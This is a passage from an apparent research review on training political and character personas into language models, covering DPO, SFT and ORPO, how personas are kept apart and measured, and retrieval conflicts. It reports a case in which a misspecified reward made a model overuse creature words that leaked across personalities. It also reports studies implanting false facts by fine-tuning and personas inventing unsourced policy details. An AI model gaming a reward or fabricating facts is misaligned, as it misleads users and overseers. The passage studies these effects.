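| Right-wing persona | −0.61 | 35% | 65% |

The two pushes are equal, but the right-wing persona still gives the left-wing answer about one time in three. It would need a push of 4.77 to be as consistent as the left-wing persona.

DPO does not correct for the personas' different starting points, because the margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference, not where it is now. Both personas start with a loss of 0.693, and both have the same loss after moving by 2. SFT initially pushes harder on the right-wing persona, which has further to go. With only two possible answers, the strength of SFT's push is 1 minus the probability of the target answer. This strength starts at 0.2 for the left-wing persona and 0.8 for the right-wing one.

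This arithmetic only partly fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose Democrat personas gained more than their Republican ones. In the example, the right-wing persona ends up weaker but *gains* more, rising from 20% to 65%. A left-leaning starting model could still produce smaller gains for right-wing personas if many questions started much further to the left and the test counted only the model's most likely answer. If the model starts by giving the right-wing answer 5% of the time, the same push raises that to 28%, but the left-wing answer is still the most likely, so the test would show no gain.

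Training two personas with the same number of preference pairs and the same settings doesn't guarantee that they will be equally strong. A developer who needs them to be should test each persona on separate questions during training, and continue training until both are equally strong.

### SFT, DPO and ORPO

The SFT loss, −log p(y⁺|x), has no term for the rejected answer, so it does not penalise the model when that answer becomes more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model, OPT-350M, on the chosen answers from a dataset of conversations. The rejected answers became more likely too, and sometimes ended up more likely than the chosen ones. The two answers in a pair share a topic, a language and a format, so training on one also teaches the model much of what it needs to produce the other. This may be why SFT slightly raised each persona's agreement with other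 groups in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

ORPO, the method that the Swiss team used for its party model, adds a mild contrast to SFT:

loss = −log P(y⁺|x) + λ × ( −log σ( log [odds(y⁺|x) / odds(y⁻|x)] ) )

Here P(y|x) is an answer's average probability per token, calculated as the exponential of its average log-probability. The odds are P/(1 − P), and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the contrast. Hong and colleagues used λ values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

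ORPO contrasts the chosen and rejected answers only mildly. If P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, with lambda at 0.1, the loss is 0.744. Halving the rejected answer's P to 0.2 reduces the loss by only 0.03, while raising the chosen answer's P to 0.6 reduces it by 0.20. If the chosen answer's P falls to 0.4 and the rejected one's to 0.2, the loss rises to 0.948 even though the gap in odds has widened, so ORPO penalises an outcome that DPO ignores.

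| | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers used | Chosen only | Chosen and rejected | Chosen and rejected |
| Reference model | None | Frozen copy | None |
| Direct push against the rejected answer | None | Strong until the margin is large | Mild |
| Main risk for a persona | Rejected answer becomes more likely too | Chosen answer becomes less likely | No explicit limit on movement from the starting model |

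Hong and colleagues report better results for ORPO than for SFT followed by DPO. After ORPO, the pretrained model Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 50.6% after SFT and DPO. But Zephyr, which another team trained with SFT and DPO, came within one percentage point of Hong and colleagues' best ORPO model on the same test. So some of ORPO's advantage over their own DPO models may come from how they set up DPO. The test measures general helpfulness, so it doesn't show which method is better for personas.

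### What SFT contributes and what DPO adds

Van Mulders and colleagues train the model with SFT and then DPO. In their account, SFT changes only the model's style, so the model still falls back on the assistant's habitual neutrality when a user challenges it. They say DPO removes this habit.

This is plausible because SFT does not directly push the model away from rejected answers, but Van Mulders and colleagues did not test it. They list a comparison of SFT alone, DPO alone and the two together as future work. Other evidence suggests that SFT does more than add style. Graham and colleagues shifted a model's politics with SFT alone, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, SFT alone raised agreement by about three-quarters as much as DPO alone.

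In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed evidence on how each training stage affects a model's opinions. They started with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They applied SFT with either WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a public dataset of synthetic tasks, and then applied preference optimisation. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand.

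SFT changed the models' stances quickly and sometimes greatly. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 73 percentage points on abortion and 38 on immigration. SFT on Alpaca left the share of neutral answers on immigration almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. With WildChat, nearly all the shifts were essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Bhatia and colleagues seem to have taken their first measurement at that point, so the change may have been even faster.

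Preference optimisation with two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, had much less effect. On abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO with UltraFeedback moved the Llama model's stances by at most 13 points, mostly in the first third of training. SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference optimisation rarely changes them, though the SimPO result makes "rarely" a little strong. They attribute the small effects to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same stance.

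Persona pairs are different because they usually contrast opposing views. Bhatia and colleagues also tested pairs with opposing views, using a larger model to write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one version of each model with the supporting answers labelled as chosen, and another with the labels swapped. The table gives the average change over the 11 topics, in percentage points, for models that first went through SFT on WildChat. PPO is the older reinforcement learning method, which uses a separate reward model.

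| Model | Method | Supportive answers, when trained to support | Opposing answers, when trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | PPO | 0 | +5 |
| Llama 3 3B | DPO | +42 | +49 |
| Llama 3 3B | SimPO | +17 | +1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | PPO | −2 | +1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | DPO | +44 | +23 |
| Qwen 3 4B | SimPO | +15 | 0 |

DPO on contrasting pairs changed the models' stances a great deal, though it took longer than SFT. On immigration, the Llama model's stance neared its final level about halfway through DPO training. The finding that SFT sets most of a model's values therefore applies to ordinary post-training, not to DPO on pairs made for a persona.

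The table does not support a general claim that PPO is stable. In the results for models that had SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposing answers by an average of 36 points. But the appendix lists identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models in that condition under all three methods. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the WildChat results are a safer guide.

Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies a stance the model already tends to take, but only partly shifts the model towards one it rarely takes. Qwen fits this description, but Llama's opposing answers rose slightly more than its supportive ones. They attribute the pattern to DPO's gradient, which they say is strongest when the chosen answer is already likely. However, the factor σ(−m) in that gradient starts at 0.5 for every pair, whichever stance the model favours. Equal pushes from different starting points, as in the 80%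 example, would explain why the rarer stance ends up weaker, without assuming a stronger gradient for likely answers.

They also state that a smaller beta keeps a DPO model closer to the reference. The derivation implies that a larger beta does this, and Arora and colleagues measured the same effect, so the statement is a poor basis for choosing beta.

The effect of beta also depends on the reference model. Van Mulders and colleagues use their SFT model as the reference for DPO, so beta keeps the persona close to a model that already expresses the party's views. Maiya and colleagues apply DPO directly to a finished assistant, then use SFT on texts in which the character reflects on itself. When the preference pairs come from another source, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen answers first, then DPO with the resulting model as the reference. They say DPO works best when the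 reference model could plausibly have written the answers being compared.

### Prompting, training and the choice of starting model

Arora and colleagues compared starting models at three stages: pretrained base models, models that had received only SFT, and finished "instruct" models. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B at all three stages, and Mistral Nemo 12B as a base and an instruct model. For each of 15 values, they tried a system prompt asking for the value, DPO on pairs chosen for the value, and both together.

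They then had every model write about 212 political issues in response to 6,360 prompts, and counted how often the target value appeared in the answers. Averaging the models at each stage gives these results:

| Starting model | Neither | Prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| After SFT | 2.9% | 29.7% | 4.1% | 34.6% |
| Instruct | 2.8% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 42.2% |

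Prompting had no effect on base models, which have not learned to follow instructions. DPO had a modest effect, and combining the two worked far better than either alone. The DPO pairs are ordinary assistant conversations, so training on them may have taught the base models to follow the system prompt as well as to express the value.

For instruct models, the pattern was almost the reverse. Most of the increase in the share of answers expressing the target value came from the prompt. DPO alone raised that share by less than two percentage points, and adding DPO to the prompt raised it by another five. The models differed widely, however. With a prompt alone, the instruct version of OLMo expressed the target value in 54% of answers and that of Llama in only 16%.

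DPO can give an instruct model a persona, despite these results. Zhao and colleagues' DPO personas moved well away from their starting models without any persona prompt, and Maiya and colleagues' characters are recognisable from a single answer. Arora and colleagues' experiment made the task harder in several ways. They trained small adapters of rank 4, whereas Maiya and colleagues used rank 64. Their pairs came from general datasets, so the two answers often differed in many ways besides the target value. An answer also counted only if a model labelled it with that value, so one trained for creativity might be missed because it was labelled "innovation" instead.

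The comparison shows how easily a prompt can hide a weak result from training. If a study tests a trained persona only with a matching system prompt, most of the effect may come from the prompt. Testing the starting model with the same prompt, and the trained model without it, would separate the prompt's effect from that of training.

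## Keeping several personas apart in one model

A developer who wants several personas from one starting model has two main options. They can train a separate adapter for each persona and load the one they need, or train a single set of weights to answer as whichever persona the prompt names. Separate adapters can't interfere with each other, but each learns only from its own persona's data. With shared weights, what the model learns for one persona can help with another, but unwanted habits can also spread between personas.

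### One adapter per persona

The program adds each adapter to the same fixed weights, so training a right-wing persona leaves an existing left-wing one exactly as it was.

Agiza and colleagues used this design for their left- and right-leaning models, and Maiya and colleagues used it for all 11 of their characters. For each character, Maiya and colleagues trained one adapter with DPO and another with SFT, then merged the two into one. Because weight changes add up in this way, a program that fails to unload one persona before loading the next will produce a mixture of the two.

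Some personas share part of their training before being trained separately. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used SFT to train personas for five positions in US politics, from "Progressive-Left" to "Conservative-Right". They first trained a general left-wing model, a centrist one and a general right-wing one. They then refined the left-wing model into two personas and the right-wing model into two more. Starting from the same partly trained model may have kept the two personas in each pair similar.

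Personas stored separately can still be similar, because they all inherit the habits of the starting model and may also share a teacher or a question format.

### One set of weights for every party

The Swiss study by Stammbach and colleagues is the clearest example of the shared design. Every training prompt has the same two parts, a statement that the model is a Swiss policy adviser in party P who replies in language L, and a request for its opinion on question Q. The team trained a single LoRA adapter on Llama 3 8B for all parties and languages.

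The data come from smartvote, a voting advice service where candidates answer 30 or 75 questions and can explain their answers in comments. About 85% of candidates have a profile, and one voter in five consults the service. The training set has 92,986 comments on 203 questions from the elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. About three-quarters are in German, most of the rest are in French, and 2% are in Italian. The comments are unevenly spread across parties, from 15,589 for the largest contributor to 3,595 for the tenth largest.

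In each preference pair, the chosen answer is a comment by a candidate of the party named in the prompt. The rejected answer is a comment on the same question, in the same language, by a candidate of another party. The same comment from the left-leaning SP can therefore be chosen when the prompt names the SP and rejected when the prompt names the right-wing SVP.

This reversal forces the model to use the party's name. Suppose the model ignores the name and favours the SP comment by d, the logarithm of the ratio of the two comments' odds. In ORPO, the contrast part of the loss is then −log σ(d) for the SP prompt and −log σ(−d) for the SVP prompt. Their average is lowest at d = 0, where it is 0.693. A model can get below 0.693 on these mirrored pairs only by answering differently for different parties.

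Two parties sometimes agree on a question. If the chosen and rejected comments both support a proposal, the model can learn only how the two candidates' writing differs. Stammbach and colleagues picked the rejected comments at random from the other parties, so their data probably include many such pairs.

They tested the model on 14 questions from 2023 that candidates had not answered in earlier elections. One of their measures was MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. A higher score means the two are more alike.

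| System | MAUVE score against real comments |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompt only | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, prompt only | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 after SFT | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 with example comments in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 after ORPO | 0.64 |

The comparison between SFT and ORPO is the most informative because both started from the same model and used the same comments. Word overlap between parties shows the same pattern, with SFT reducing it by 30% compared with ChatGPT 3.5 and ORPO by about half. Training on the contrast between parties therefore seems to help separate personas that share weights, although the two methods also used different training settings.

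Adding example comments to the prompt worked about as well as SFT, which makes it useful for anyone who has a few good examples but no budget for training. A model also scores higher on MAUVE if it sounds like a Swiss candidate, whatever view it expresses, so part of each gain may come from style.

In human comparisons, the ORPO model represented the parties more accurately than its competitors but was slightly less nuanced. It won 60% of the 35 comparisons in which the losing answer lost because it was inaccurate, and 44% of another 27 in which the losing answer was less nuanced.

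The shared design is harder to update than separate adapters. If one party changes its position on nuclear power, retraining the shared model could also alter its answers for the other parties. Adding more attributes to the prompt can also fail. Stammbach and colleagues tried attributes such as canton, age and gender in early experiments with Mistral and DPO, without success.

### How a habit leaks between personas

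OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a leak between personas in ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality added a system prompt with instructions to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also trained its models to follow that prompt, using reinforcement learning with a reward for the Nerdy style. The company did not know that the reward favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

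In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one. The company then found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

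To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though the reward applied only to answers written with the prompt.

The habit can be concentrated in one personality and still leak into the others, because the leak finding concerns relative growth. Suppose the word "goblin" appears in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 8,000 others. If both rates rise tenfold, they become 1 in 10 and 1 in 800. The Nerdy personality still accounts for most goblins, but the habit has grown by the same factor everywhere else. A developer who checked only which persona used the word most would wrongly think that the prompt was confining the habit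 to that persona.

The habit also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses its models' answers as SFT examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI had to instruct Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them.

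This case involved reinforcement learning rather than DPO, so it doesn't show how often preference pairs cause leaks. OpenAI does not describe training a comparable model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test of the reward's effect. But the underlying problem could also occur with DPO. If every training example names the persona, the data has no examples of how the model should behave when the prompt does not name it.

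The mirrored pairs in the Swiss study offer some protection against leaks between personas. A habit typical of SVP candidates appears in rejected answers whenever the prompt names another party, so training discourages the model from using it there. A developer could extend this to the ordinary assistant by adding prompts with no persona, where the chosen answer is normal and the rejected answer is in character. Separate adapters prevent leaks through shared weights, but not leaks through data, such as when answers from one persona end up in another's training set.

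Creature words are also unusually easy to notice and count. A slight political slant could spread from one persona to the rest in the same way and go undetected for much longer.

### Measuring the distance between personas

To show that two personas are distinct, researchers need to measure the distance between them. They most often use political questionnaires. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It produces two scores between −10 and 10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian).

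Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. They could then calculate how a model would score if its answers didn't depend on the statements. Random answers average out at the centre, so a weak model can look moderate. If the first option is "strongly disagree", a model that always picks it scores 4.36 on the social scale and looks authoritarian.

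They then gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models at three levels of numerical precision. For each model, persona and precision level, they used 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other details. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer also changed the result. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre under every persona. Its answers pointed in the expected direction exactly as often as they would by chance, so its central scores do not reflect moderate views.

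Larger models are not always more stable. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B had a stability score of 0.93 out of 1 when the order of the answer options changed, but only 0.68 when the prompt was reworded. A one-point difference between two personas, measured with a single prompt wording, is therefore weak evidence that they are distinct.

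Voting-advice statements resemble questionnaire items, but they come from real elections and cover specific policies. When Stammbach and colleagues entered ChatGPT's answers to 30 smartvote questions, seven of its 12 closest matches were candidates of the Green Liberals or their youth party. This result is easier to interpret than a coordinate, but it also comes from a single wording.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, checked the effects of wording much more thoroughly. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice services and tested each with paraphrases, a negation, an opposite statement, reversed answer options and six prompt templates, sampling 30 answers each time. Only six of 15 models passed at least half of these robustness tests on average. The researchers excluded the other nine because an unstable answer can't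 show what a model's opinion is.

Even a stable multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model writes. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) compared the side that models chose in survey questions with the side they were easier to steer towards in open-ended writing. The two matched 51.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

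Open-ended writing is closer to how people use these models, but an LLM judge usually has to score it. In Liu and colleagues' check on 1,200 statements, GPT-4 agreed closely with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it only had to decide which of two opposing positions a statement supported. For Agiza and colleagues, GPT-4 placed answers on a scale from 0 to 20, which requires an idea of where the centre is.

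A judge's own political lean could distort its notion of the centre. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, 64% of its economic answers were still left-wing, compared with 71% without a persona. The persona mainly made it choose milder options. A judge with the same notion of the centre would rate mildly left-wing answers as neutral. This would affect the measured positions of two personas more than the distance between them, since an error that shifts both scores equally cancels out.

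A classifier can test whether personas are distinct without a political scale. Maiya and colleagues trained a small language model to identify which of their 11 characters had written an answer. If it succeeds, the characters are distinguishable, but they could differ only in something trivial. Liu and colleagues had this problem with a similar classifier and had to delete phrases that revealed the persona, such as "As a politically conservative individual". A high score also doesn't show that a persona is accurate, because a classifier could easily tell apart two party personas that both misstate their manifestos.

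Maiya and colleagues also measured personality by having a model choose between traits. They gave it two words from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and a judge decided which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such answers, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, as chess does for players. A trait gets a high score if the model often chooses it over others.

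This method does not rely on the model's description of itself, but its results depend heavily on the judge. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air as the judge, which had also written the chosen answers in training. That judge may be especially good at recognising a trait when the trained model expresses it as GLM would.

### How distinct the trained personas are

All the studies that trained opposing political personas separated left from right on at least one measure. Agiza and colleagues trained theirs with DPO and tracked them with the Political Compass and GPT-4's scores. Both measures moved in the intended direction for each persona. The GPT-4 test used only five prompts, two of them identical, and the paper plots the scores during training but gives no number for the final distance.

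One of their examples shows that two personas can be far apart without both being accurate. They asked two Mistral models about their ideology after SFT on social media posts. The right-leaning model's answer was "a conservative" and the left-leaning model's was "a libertarian", which is a strange description of the Democratic views it was meant to learn.

Weeber and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of DPO. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and asked the model whether it agreed with each one. For the left-wing persona, the chosen answer was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones. For the right-wing persona, they swapped the labels. Both personas were therefore trained on the same statements, and the model could not learn either one by always agreeing. With two versions of each prompt, each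 persona had 20,000 preference pairs.

Separate adapters were trained for Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The personas moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues tested. The right-wing personas moved much further because both starting models already leaned left. Training on a broader selection of manifesto statements had a weaker effect, probably because many of them had little to do with those issues.

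However, the test closely resembled the training. Both asked for agreement or disagreement, and the training prompts used templates from the test. Weeber and colleagues therefore also had the models write short opinion pieces on 12 choices, such as the choice between privatisation and public ownership, and used Llama 3.1 70B to judge them. The left-wing personas wrote the most left-leaning texts and the right-wing personas the least, but almost all the models still leaned left overall, so a persona that gives right-wing answers on the test may still write left-leaning prose.

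Personas with similar positions are harder to separate. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, Paschalides and colleagues found that SFT increased the average distance between the Progressive-Left and centrist personas from 2.4 points, with prompting alone, to 7.4. The two left-wing personas remained only 1.0 point apart, and the two right-wing personas 1.9 points apart. Neither of these two gaps was statistically significant, but with only three starting models, the test could easily miss a real difference.

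Paschalides and colleagues also asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills from the US Congress, and used the decisions to calculate an ideology score between 0 (left) and 1 (right). The same method places real politicians on this scale. The table shows the gap between neighbouring personas.

| Starting model | Two left positions, prompt only | Two left positions, after SFT | Two right positions, prompt only | Two right positions, after SFT |
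|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

SFT widened the gap in three of the six cases and narrowed it in the other three. In Llama 3, it almost erased the difference between the two left-wing personas, whereas the corresponding groups of real politicians are 0.13 apart. Even the two extremes moved closer together, from 0.72 to 0.76 apart with prompting to between 0.53 and 0.65 after SFT. This contradicts the Political Compass result, where SFT separated the extremes much more than prompting did. The bill task named the party of each bill's sponsor, which may have given the prompted models an easy cue.

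These results do not support the general claim by Paschalides and colleagues that fine-tuning consistently beats prompting. Their training data may also have contributed to the blurring. For one training task, they assembled sets of five statements, one from each position, choosing combinations that minimised contradictions between neighbouring positions. This reflects real politics, but it gives the model little basis for telling neighbours apart. DPO with pairs from neighbouring positions might work better because it would train directly on their disagreements.

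Maiya and colleagues used trait choices to study a different question, whether the same persona comes out alike in different models. They compared the trait rankings of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Training all three for the "loving" character with DPO and SFT made their rankings much more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

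This is good evidence that the method gives consistent results, but it does not measure how far apart two characters are. Comparing the rankings of different characters in the same model is more useful for that. In Llama, the loving character and the "flourishing" one, which puts humanity's welfare first, both moved away from traits such as arrogance. The flourishing character was more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving one was gentler and more contemplative. The malicious character moved in roughly the opposite direction from both. As with political positions, the method clearly separates opposites, but similar characters differ less.

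### Personas cross language boundaries

A multilingual model could in principle express different opinions in English and French. Weeber and colleagues tested this by training only on English statements and asking the questions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages came from the right-wing Llama persona, on the welfare state.

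This is convenient for a developer who wants the same persona in several languages, since English data may be enough. But it also means language does not keep personas apart. If a developer trains a conservative persona for English-speaking users, German-speaking users of the same weights will probably get it too. The Swiss model avoids this problem because each prompt specifies both the party and the language, so the two can vary independently.

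The English-only training may have made the models less likely to answer clearly in other languages. In French, 98% of the untrained models' answers clearly agreed or disagreed, compared with 87% of the trained models' answers. In English, the figures were 99% and 96%. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the trained models may sometimes have answered in English. The untrained figures cover six models and the trained ones only two of these, so part of the difference could come from the choice of models. All five languages are Western European and well represented in training data, so the result may not extend to Arabic or Chinese.

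### What prompting alone achieves

Prompting alone separates personas better in larger models. Bernardelle and colleagues gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had them take the Political Compass Test as each person. They then repeated the test after adding the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to every description. The table shows how far the labels moved the average scores in four of the models. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

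| Model | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.8 | −0.4 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −1.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | +7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.8 | −2.4 | +5.6 | +6.9 |

With a single added label, Llama 3.1 70B produced two personas 5.7 points apart on economics and 9.1 points apart on social questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the left-libertarian persona was further right on economics than the right-authoritarian one. Two other small models also moved right when told to be left-libertarian. The reason may be that "libertarian" often describes people who favour free markets in the United States, but Bernardelle and colleagues did not test this.

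Debevc and colleagues found a similar effect of model size. With a libertarian-left prompt, 84% of Gemma 3 27B's economic answers and 94% of its social answers pointed in the requested direction. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 57% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Even large models struggled to portray the authoritarian left. Excluding the smallest model, an average of 74% of economic answers leaned left as requested, but only 48% of social answers leaned authoritarian. Liu and colleagues had found the same weakness in older models when a persona combined views that rarely go together, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. On political topics, those older models took the requested position in 92% of statements for typical combinations and 76% for unusual ones.

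None of these prompting tests included a trained persona, and neither Agiza and colleagues nor Weeber and colleagues compared their trained personas with prompted ones. Maiya and colleagues compared trained and prompted characters. Their judge picked the more coherent of two in-character answers, and chose the trained model's 89% of the time for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. They thought the margin was smaller for Gemma because, when prompted, it played its characters less theatrically than the other two did, which left less for training to improve.

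A prompt may therefore be enough to make a large model answer a questionnaire differently for opposing personas. Training could help more with parties whose views don't fit a familiar label, because the model can learn positions from their own statements that the label fails to bring out. Most of the political personas in these training studies fall on a single left-right scale, so the studies don't show how well this works.

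## What retrieved documents do to a trained persona

A persona that uses retrieval can draw its answers from what training stored in its weights and from the passages in its prompt. Suppose a developer trains a persona on a party's 2019 manifesto, which promises to freeze rents. If retrieval fetches that promise, the two sources agree, and the passage mainly supplies detail. If it fetches a later manifesto in which the party has dropped the promise, the sources conflict. If a user asks about a subject the party has never addressed, neither source has an answer, and the model must either admit this or make something up.

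Park, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* that characters built on retrieval tend to make things up when they lack the knowledge to answer a question. Training could make this worse for a party persona, because if the rejected answers include non-committal ones, the persona may also learn not to admit that its party has no policy.

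### When weights and documents conflict

Most research on conflicts between weights and documents concerns facts, which are easier to score than political views. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small models before and after their training as assistants. They put false statements in the prompt, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. When the statement was a single sentence, the base models gave the false answer 65–87% of the time and the assistants 22–37%. When a longer passage described Messi's career in the NBA, the assistants gave the false answer 88–99% of the time. A manifesto passage is more like the longer text, so training as an assistant would probably do little to protect a persona from it.

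A document's influence also depends on whether the model has already answered the question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), five large models answered 450 factual questions with a false one-sentence document in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time when the document came with the question, but 85.1% of the time when the model had already given its own answer. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. These models accepted short false statements far more readily than Pandere's assistants did, but the models, facts and prompts all differed. Jeripity Venkata argues that differences in set-up explain many of the contradictions in this research.

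After a model had given an answer, it was also less likely to switch to the document's answer if the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed the document on 85% of the most obscure items and 54% of the best known. Similarly, a contrary document may be less likely to override a party's central promise, which appears in many training pairs, than a minor promise.

Fine-tuning can make information harder to dislodge than a prompt can. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B false facts, describing them in a system prompt and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact. Both methods led the model to use the facts in related tasks. When told to question what it had learned, the prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned model usually kept it unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge. The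 fine-tuning resembled pretraining and used no preference pairs, so a few thousand DPO pairs may not instil a party's views as firmly.

### The Flemish coalition simulation

Van Mulders and colleagues combined trained personas with retrieval on a larger scale. They simulated the coalition talks after the 2019 Flemish election, using the three parties that formed the real government: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

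Each party had its own adapter for Gemma 3 27B and its own store of manifesto passages. At each turn, the program switched to the active party's adapter, searched that party's store and added as many as five passages to the prompt as strict limits on what the party could concede. The parties first set out their positions, including the points they would not give up. A mediator then drafted an agreement and revised it over four rounds. Van Mulders and colleagues chose four because further rounds had added little in early trials. The talks covered 22 policy areas, and the team ran the simulation three times.

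A separate judge model, Qwen3.6 27B, then traced each provision in the final agreements back through the parties' opening statements to the retrieved passages, and checked whether the provision appeared in the real 2019 agreement. The table covers 2,629 classifications from the three runs. A provision can count more than once if it came from several parties.

| Origin of provision | Share of all provisions | Fully present in the real agreement | Partly present |
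|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from a manifesto | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% |
| Weakened manifesto promise | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% |
| Combination of different promises | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% |
| In an opening statement, but without a source | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% |
| Invented during the debate | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% |
| All provisions | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% |

Retrieval did not stop the models from inventing policy. The judge found no source for 28.9% of the provisions, although the parties could draw on their manifestos at every turn. A guarantee against forced school mergers came word for word from the N-VA manifesto, but a target of spending 1.15% of national product on education had no source. Many of the inventions were details such as budgets, percentages and deadlines. Negotiating parties need figures that their manifestos often lack, and the training pairs may have taught the personas to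 sound specific.

However, some of these provisions may not be inventions. The judge compared them with the passages that the search had retrieved, not with the complete manifestos. If a persona correctly recalled a promise from its training and the search had missed it, the judge would have found no source. The categories therefore cannot separate invention from accurate recall, though checking the unsupported provisions against the full manifestos would help.

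Nobody checked the judge's labels by hand either. Van Mulders and colleagues ran the judge twice on each simulation, and the share of provisions it found fully present in the real agreement changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the judge was consistent, but it doesn't show whether the labels were correct.

Provisions taken directly from a manifesto were at least partly present in the real agreement 53% of the time, against 25% for those invented during the debate, which suggests that the judge's labels reflect a real difference. This is weaker evidence that the simulation reproduced the negotiation. The real agreement came from the same three parties with the same manifestos, so promises picked at random from those manifestos would also have matched some of it. Gemma 3's pretraining data may also have included the real agreement, which the Flemish government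 published in 2019, years before the model existed. The study has no baseline to account for either possibility.

The match also varied widely by subject. In education, 23.2% of provisions were fully present in the real agreement, compared with 1.1% in finance and budget, where invented figures reduced the match most. The scoring did not distinguish contradictions from omissions. For example, one simulated provision strengthened Unia, Belgium's equality body, which the real agreement wound down, but the judge could only mark the provision as absent.

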